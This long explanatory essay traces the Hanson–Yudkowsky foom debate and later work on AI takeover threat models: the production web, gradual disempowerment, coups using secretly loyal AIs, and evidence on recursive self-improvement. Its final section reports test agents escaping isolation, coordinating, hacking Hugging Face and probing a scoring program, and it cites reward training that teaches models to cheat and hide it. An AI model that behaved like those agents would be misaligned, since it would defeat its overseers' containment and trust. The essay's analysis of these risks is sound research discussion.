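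In economics, a *principal* pays an agent to act on the principal's behalf, as an owner hires a manager. The owner cannot see everything the manager knows and does, so the manager can get more than it would take to hire him, an excess called an *agency rent*. The owner may also get worse results than if he could see everything the manager did.

Hanson thought these losses should grow roughly in step with the value of the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager produces $100,000 after ordinary pay, takes $10,000 of it in rent and wastes another $10,000. The owner keeps $80,000. If a more capable manager produces $1 million and the losses grow in proportion, the owner keeps $800,000. The owner would end up worse off than before only if losses rose from 20% of the total to more than 92%. Hanson knew of no research suggesting this would happen. Economists usually assume that agents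 are perfectly rational, and they still find modest rents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

Hanson also listed conditions that do make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and information, noisy results, and agents' ability to coordinate easily with one another. Several of these might apply to AI, including the last, if Yudkowsky was right that AIs would coordinate very well. Even if Hanson is right that an agent's intelligence alone does not ruin the principal, AI agents could be unusually hard to manage because of the other conditions he listed.

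Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, took up the example of the monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). He cited Edward V of England, who lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector Richard III. He also cited Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, who was about ten when his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where courts punish serious betrayal, and that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to punish powerful AIs in the same way. A reader objected that Armstrong had selected his cases. To establish that the gap in ability matters, he would need to show that child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do. His examples show only that the worst outcome is possible where nobody can enforce the agreement.

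The fullest answer came in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), a post by Tom Davidson and a co-author. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich over time, and that people would then share the world with a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

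People can become richer while controlling a smaller share of the future. Suppose people's wealth grows from 100 to 1,000 while AI systems' wealth grows from 1 to 4,000. People are ten times richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 99% to 20%. Research on agents can help estimate how quickly AIs would accumulate wealth, but not what they would do with it. Davidson and his co-author admitted that Hanson's reading had been reasonable, since the original post suggested that people would eventually be worse off even without a conflict.

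They also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found only two papers. Most models assume that courts will enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Such models cannot test Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI finds an action its makers never considered. But AIs are easy to copy, and competition among copies might push rents down.

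Hanson replied in the comments that people can accuse any theory in any field of making unrealistic assumptions. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have reason to build models of unawareness if such models taught anything. He also said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with those who thought AI was radically different. This repeats his 2008 complaint that Yudkowsky preferred new theories to tested ones. The complaint is stronger against a general fear of clever agents than against Christiano's clarified argument, in which Christiano accepts the standard theory and asks what happens after the agents have been paid.

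In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said that even if AI agents proved unusually troublesome, that would not justify trying to solve the problem so early. He said that people would know more about the problem later, and that the money and effort could be used for other things in the meantime.

### Critch's production web

Christiano's second failure still needs AIs with goals of their own. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that people could lose control mainly because of how systems compete. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he described processes that continue no matter which person or machine carries out each step. In his example, a group is walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches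 up. Someone who wants to keep a friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop the friend alone.

His main story is the *production web*. Competing companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and managers find that it can do almost all their work. Firms that do not use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, property and manufacturing then start trading mostly with each other, because they negotiate faster than people can. One of them develops software that does engineering too, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

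These companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need to follow the companies' activity. The law does not help, because it judges companies largely by whether consumers benefit, and goods have never been so cheap. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving humanity's long-term interests, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need, until people can no longer survive.

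Critch then changed the details. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to avoid losing business, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper until the stricter ones give way. The ending is the same because competition rewards faster production, no matter who takes each step. He concluded that aligning or shutting down particular systems would not be enough, and that society would also need ways to make competition less intense.

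He also told fast versions. In one, a company releases software for bargaining in a new digital currency. Within 90 days, automated organisations built on it can predict how human institutions will behave, and early in the second year they are covering the Earth with factories. Three of them divide the planet between them to avoid a fight. Speed and the number of winners can therefore vary separately:

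| | One winner | Many powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | States merge by treaty over a century | Production web over several years |
| **Fast** | Yudkowsky's local explosion | Automated organisations take over in little more than a year |

Christiano raised the main objection to the story. He argued that a firm whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders can also be fully automated, trade with the other firms and produce just as efficiently as they do. He asked where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. For example, the shareholders want to keep breathing, so an AI that served them would not use up the oxygen.

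Critch's story only partly addresses the question, because the companies' real objectives are opaque results of training, so the AIs may be misaligned after all. A version with faithful AIs needs a conflict between what is good for each firm's owners and what is good for everyone. Suppose a factory earns its owners $10 million a year and does $100 million of damage spread evenly over the world's population. A thousand owners would together bear about $12 of the damage. An AI that served only the owners' income would build the factory, and so would its competitors, as with the fish farms. However, faithful AIs could also warn governments and help them negotiate limits, so the story still needs a reason why those efforts fail. Critch's answer is competition between countries, which is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that no agreement would hold.

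One reader of the post thought that a slower takeoff would reduce both dangers, but would reduce the danger from a single AI much more than the danger from many AIs. If so, failures among many AIs would make up most of the remaining risk in a slow takeoff.

Critch's list of earlier work on similar processes includes "Meditations on Moloch" and Alexander's idea of an "ascended economy" of companies that run without people, but not the 2008 debate. Alexander developed the idea of an ascended economy while responding to *The Age of Em*, which indirectly connects Hanson's emulations to the production web. Critch's account of competition does not depend on that connection, since he also drew on research into arms races, industrial accidents and the structure of markets.

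### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the argument from firms to society as a whole. They claimed that people could permanently lose influence over the future even if AI improved in small steps and no AI ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues began by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also need human labour and thought, so they must keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. The researchers thought this need mattered more than deliberate steering and was easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Past regimes have seized property and committed genocide, but they still depended on people and eventually collapsed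 if they could not meet basic human needs.

In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the customer earns money by doing other useful work. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Competition pushes firms to let AI do the work, since close human supervision slows them down. Employers also face taxes and safety rules for human workers that do not apply to machines. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes the change harder to avoid.

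The authors distinguished two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but AI systems make most of the decisions and most economic activity serves purposes other than theirs. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. To use invented figures, a household's income might double from $30,000 to $60,000 while competition from AI raises the cost of the land, food and energy it needs from $10,000 to $80,000. The household could not afford these necessities, even if entertainment were cheap.

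Culture has also depended on people, because ideas, customs and stories have so far spread through human minds. A belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI can now write, recommend and discuss cultural works, so ideas could spread because they suit machines. The authors gave the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the authors feared that in the extreme case an ideology could be ruinous for people and still flourish, because it could spread without them.

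States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. In the authors' account, governments educated their populations and widened political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing could also depend less on its citizens. It would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd, and it could detect a planned protest before it began.

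One system may not be able to correct another. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Giving the state power to protect culture from AI would increase that dependence, and giving voters more power over the state would not help if AI had already shaped what they wanted. Companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

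Much of this, including the collapse of wages and the reliance on capital, resembles the em economy without the emulations. Hanson expected the ems' own fears to protect human property, but Kulveit and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that the state would keep protecting people whose work and taxes it no longer needed. They were also more pessimistic than Hanson about a future in which people lost control but still lived comfortably, which they considered a catastrophe. If ems inherited the world, they might carry on many human values, whereas a network of automated firms might carry on none of them.

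Some of the borrowing is explicit. Kulveit and colleagues cite *The Age of Em* on the advantages of workers that employers can copy, Christiano on the difficulty of supervising AI labour, and Alexander on AI systems that in effect own themselves. Other similarities have different sources. One of their charts shows human wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete, much as in Hanson's 1998 growth model, but they credit a 2024 study by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Their argument about taxes and armies comes from research on how states developed. One co-author has since said in an interview that competition would favour beings that pursue growth for its own sake, which closely resembles Hanson's account of colonists in space.

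*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Its diagram of this danger shows workers losing their jobs and then being unable to afford to live. On this view, much of the remedy depends on how societies adopt AI and support people, not only on how developers build it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. Building AI takes investment, electricity, chip factories and political stability. If millions of people lost their incomes, falling sales or a revolt might stop AI progress long before people became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues expected countries that slowed down to lose out to those that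 did not, but this competition would not keep progress going if the disruption affected all of them.

Christiano's question to Critch applies here too. If each AI serves its owner faithfully, owners could tell their AIs to protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that AI work would be too fast and complex for people to supervise, and that each owner would gain by delegating more. The first point is a doubt about whether the AIs would be faithful. The second is a coordination problem, which good advice from AIs might make easier to solve. The paper makes a strong case that people would lose the protection of being needed. It is less convincing in arguing that nothing could replace that protection, although Kulveit and colleagues said nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for replacing it.

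### One winner, machine or human

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the older picture of a single winning AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Yudkowsky's default case of 2008, the AI's wrong goals came from its haphazard changes to itself. In the book, they come from ordinary training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, without understanding what goals it has acquired. Evolution likewise selected people for having children, but people came to use contraception and enjoy artificial sweeteners.

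Yudkowsky and Soares told the story of an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and eventually causes human extinction. They called for an international ban on building superintelligence. Their argument about goals is close to Christiano's second failure and does not itself require a fast takeoff. They differ from Christiano mainly over how far AI will have spread through society before it becomes dangerous, and so over how much people could learn from weaker systems.

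A single winner could also be human. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. Davidson, who co-wrote the reply to Hanson, wrote it with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Seizing a country today requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A leader with enough capable AIs would not need them. The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or company might openly replace staff with AIs loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI developer might give its AIs a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to the systems they help to build. A small group might keep the most capable AIs to itself and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

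This is much like Shulman's state project of 2008, with trained AIs in place of loyal copies. Davidson and his co-authors may have reached the idea independently, because anyone who studied past coups could see that it matters whether soldiers refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same observation about armies, but in its account that protection can be lost without conspirators. In a coup, the AIs may do exactly what their controllers want, so making an AI obedient does not remove the danger.

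Davidson and his co-authors recommended that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several parties. Sharing access would make it harder for one group to win, but it could also bring more competitors into the kind of race that Critch described, unless they agreed on limits. A single national project would reduce competition at home but give more power to whoever controlled it.

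## How the 2008 predictions have fared by 2026

No AI has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, and nobody has built an em, so the largest predictions of 2008 remain open. But events have tested several of Hanson and Yudkowsky's narrower claims about which kind of machine would come first, how much it would need to learn from people, and how easily rivals would catch up.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's DeepMind laboratory announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its core was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance. Earlier versions used two networks and started by learning from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero had one network, learned only by playing against itself, and played better than any human after three days.

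Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. Players had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program did better without any of it. Hanson had expected such accumulated knowledge to prevent sudden gains. He had also expected AI firms to depend on components from many suppliers, but AlphaGo Zero needed few. The speed of progress impressed Yudkowsky too, because in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. He had lost money betting against this.

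AlphaGo Zero's speed of learning makes a fast takeoff easier to believe. But the program did not redesign itself, so it is no evidence for recursive self-improvement, which was the basis for most of Yudkowsky's case.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Programmers already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most software has to combine these tools in complicated ways, and he doubted that any single new tool would change that. He summarised a separate exchange about Go in *How Different AGI Software*. There he accepted that a small team can innovate in secret and that one innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but he still thought that small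 innovations together make a bigger difference.

Go is also unusually easy for a program to learn on its own. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so the program can generate its own training data, but it cannot learn a drug's side effects this way. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He said that Hanson's position would then depend on facts about the world being very hard for a fast AI to absorb, and that people should write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

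A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view suggested checking whether AI systems would become more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. This was a better test than any one program, and language models soon provided much of the evidence.

### Language models came first

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. It is not a brain emulation, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. It only partly resembles the hand-coded AI of 2008, because people write the training program but not most of what the model learns.

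In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through the e-book for claims that later events had tested. The resulting post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scores each claim by asking whether the outcome would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or to someone who believed Hanson.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
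| Which comes first? | Programmed AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need huge amounts of computing? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Very much | Unclear |
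| Will a few large insights be enough? | Yes | No | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and complained that it was painful to find clear predictions in 700 pages. Readers disputed several verdicts.

The clearest case is Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use Cyc's contents should come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. The reverse happened. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, but language models have made that idea look much less far-fetched.

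Yet these models also support Hanson's broader claim that knowledge matters. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for the work on data, more than for architecture. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game in which players cannot see everything, had to learn from human games first. Hanson was right that an AI would need a great deal of content, though he was wrong about how it would get it. Entering facts by hand did not produce understanding, as Yudkowsky predicted, but he underestimated how useful human knowledge would be to a machine that could learn from it.

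The breadth of language models' abilities supports Yudkowsky's view. He argued that a machine with a human skill such as biological research could probably learn other jobs too, whereas Hanson expected broad ability to need thousands of specialised modules. A single, fairly simple network can now write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine, which counts against Hanson by the test proposed in 2017.

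Yudkowsky has claimed more credit than the e-book supports. He later recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars even though the brain has no "Car Design Cortex", but 1a3orn searched the e-book for the relevant words and could not find the remark. The e-book does contain Yudkowsky's claim about breadth, but that is not a prediction that the design would be simple.

The dispute over insights is harder to score because nobody has defined how large an insight has to be to count. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company's GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which sounds like Hanson's account. A reader of the post answered that the main difference was much more computing power, and that later programmers would probably match GPT-4 with very simple code once they had removed the first version's clumsy fixes.

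### The desktop computer and the data centre

Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996. Hanson thought AI usually succeeded when hardware became cheap enough for people to use old methods on a larger scale.

The modern period of AI began much as Hanson described. In 2012 the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, used graphics chips to train a far larger network than before in about a week. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing used for training then doubled every six months until 2020. Eight years at that rate is 16 doublings, or about a 65,000-fold increase.

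A defender of Yudkowsky could distinguish between training a model and running it. Training a language model takes a data centre, but a laptop can run a small one, so a finished mind might still fit on a desktop. In 2023 the models that fitted on a laptop were much weaker than the largest ones. Yudkowsky has also blamed the need for so much computing on researchers' limits rather than on any fact about computer science. He may be right, but nobody in the last decade found the method needing less computing that would confirm it.

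The need for computing also makes a local explosion less likely to surprise everyone. A project that needs enormous numbers of chips has to raise money, buy equipment and use a great deal of electricity, so it is harder to hide than a team in a basement. However, few organisations can afford such a project, which limits the number of rivals.

### What each man now says

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued in 2008. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a general system needed, and by how quickly its abilities grew with more computing power. But he also concluded that AI might reach or pass human ability in some respects through scale alone, without redesigning itself, so the world might spend some time with very capable systems before a foom began. This weakens his original account, because it would give people an opportunity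 to study such systems that his scenario of a takeoff in weeks or hours had largely ruled out.

In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson (2023) replied to a wave of alarm about ChatGPT. He still expected AI to cause the next great increase in growth, probably in the next few centuries, and expected the increase to take about a decade. He considered foom logically possible but very unlikely, because so many things would have to happen together. One small project would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep others from using it. The resulting system would have to be better than everyone else at nearly everything, manage its own huge internal organisation, and have plans of its own. To be dangerous, it would also have to behave well in tests and then acquire very different goals, too quickly or too secretly for its owners to notice.

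Some of these conditions are stricter than the danger requires. For example, a system whose goals were wrong from the start could be dangerous without those goals changing. Only the condition about keeping others out separates a local explosion from shared growth, and it is still Hanson's best objection.

Hanson called chatbots "especially unlike" the systems that people feared, since they did not improve themselves or pursue hidden plans. This argument has held up less well, because companies have since turned language models into *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and use them for AI research. In a note added to the same post, he said that a model able to predict text and actions at a human level would still need great skill at designing and testing new AI systems before it could attempt a foom. Developers are now trying to measure that skill.

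### Short leads and what they show

Rivals have caught up quickly so far. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the lead in capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch's Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models.

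Hanson's argument about leakage would lead us to expect this. He had predicted that AI designs would vary widely at first and then converge, as car designs did. Most developers now use a single type of network, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text at once. Researchers publish many of their methods. Knowledge also leaks through products, because people can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, as hobbyists did with GPT-4.

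But Yudkowsky's claim was about AIs trading what they had learned with each other, and the evidence on that is less one-sided. Researchers can connect a language model to one that handles images. They can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, though readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that this generally works only if the models shared the early part of their training. Developers still mostly train each new model from scratch. Knowledge has spread more easily among the people who build AI than among the AIs themselves, but sharing among people might matter less if AIs did most of the building.

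A short lead today also doesn't rule out a decisive one later. A four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of only 1.4 if capability doubles every eight months, but by a factor of 16 if it doubles every month and more than 100,000 if it doubles every week. The lag might also shrink, since faster AIs could help rivals copy the leader. Counting past changes in the lead cannot establish whether faster growth or faster copying would have the larger effect.

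Such counts also depend on models that outsiders can test. A company may have a better model that it has not released, or may secretly know how to improve its models faster. Yudkowsky's scenario depends mostly on secret knowledge of how to improve models.

### Does AI research now feed itself?

AI might accelerate its own progress even if nobody made any more chips. The condition for this is the same as in Shulman's 2008 model, with AIs in place of ems. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows but, unlike a process with *k* below 1, does not die out. This condition assumes that people no longer slow the work and that experiments need no extra chips. If experiments could not go faster, they would limit the overall gain, by Amdahl's law.

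Companies now publish figures on how much AI helps their research, but these figures don't measure *r*. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its language model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November after spending 11 weeks on interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If that is right, the models would have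 improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the next year, but said AI could not yet make very large contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives reasons to treat the assessment with caution. Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors, so readers cannot check the estimate properly. The removal also bears on leakage, because it shows a company deliberately protecting what it knew about speeding up AI research.

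Even an accurate estimate for one year would not show that progress is self-reinforcing. A tool that raises the pace from 1 to 1.9 leaves it at 1.9 unless later gains raise it further. To detect such feedback, METR would have to repeat the measurement and see whether the speedup keeps growing.

In OpenAI's report of 18 November, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so some of the gain may not come from better models.

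The average combines very different success rates. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Suppose, for illustration, that a 100-hour project consists of 40 hours of monitoring, 30 of launching and 30 of coding. If agents took over those percentages of the hours, people would still have about 50 hours of work, so the project would go at most twice as fast. Researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, but the tasks agents complete least often still limit the overall speedup.

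Ideas matter most to the 2008 argument because Yudkowsky blamed EURISKO's failure on a lack of insight. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. In work on later training and safety monitoring, researchers still credited people with every idea. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long, while others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop".

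Experiments in which a model alters itself directly are much less advanced. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one by researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities. They let a model edit the 27 billion numbers that store what it has learned, without further training. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

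Each session started again from the original numbers, so no gain built on an earlier one. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve itself, but not that one improvement helps it find the next. Wen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the published research as a whole in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Some systems can keep useful changes and even, in limited settings, get better at making them, but no study has established that their improvement reliably accelerates.

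Christiano nevertheless expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates more of AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that this could soon produce billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. His warning need not contradict his 2018 forecast, since a takeoff he would call slow can still leave governments very little time.

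### Many agents from one developer

An incident in July 2026 fits neither of the original pictures well. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of its agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and many broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

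Yudkowsky had imagined one AI that outgrew everyone else, but here hundreds of agents cooperated without any takeoff. Hanson had imagined that trade and law would keep order among many minds with rival owners, but these agents all came from one company and had no customers or property to lose. They look more like the groups of copies in Shulman's papers, except that Shulman expected developers to choose copies for their loyalty, and these agents acted together against their developer's limits.

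About 500 agents did not join. How much this supports Hanson's doubt that copies would stay united depends on why they didn't, since an agent that refused is better evidence for his view than one that never received the messages. The other 700 cooperated, which supports Yudkowsky's belief that AIs would coordinate well, at least on a narrow task.

Christiano thinks the attack unfolded much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. He blames the practice of training models by rewarding high scores, which can teach a model to cheat and, when developers punish cheating, to hide it better. His explanation does not depend on one company being far ahead, so competitors that train their agents the same way could produce the same behaviour.
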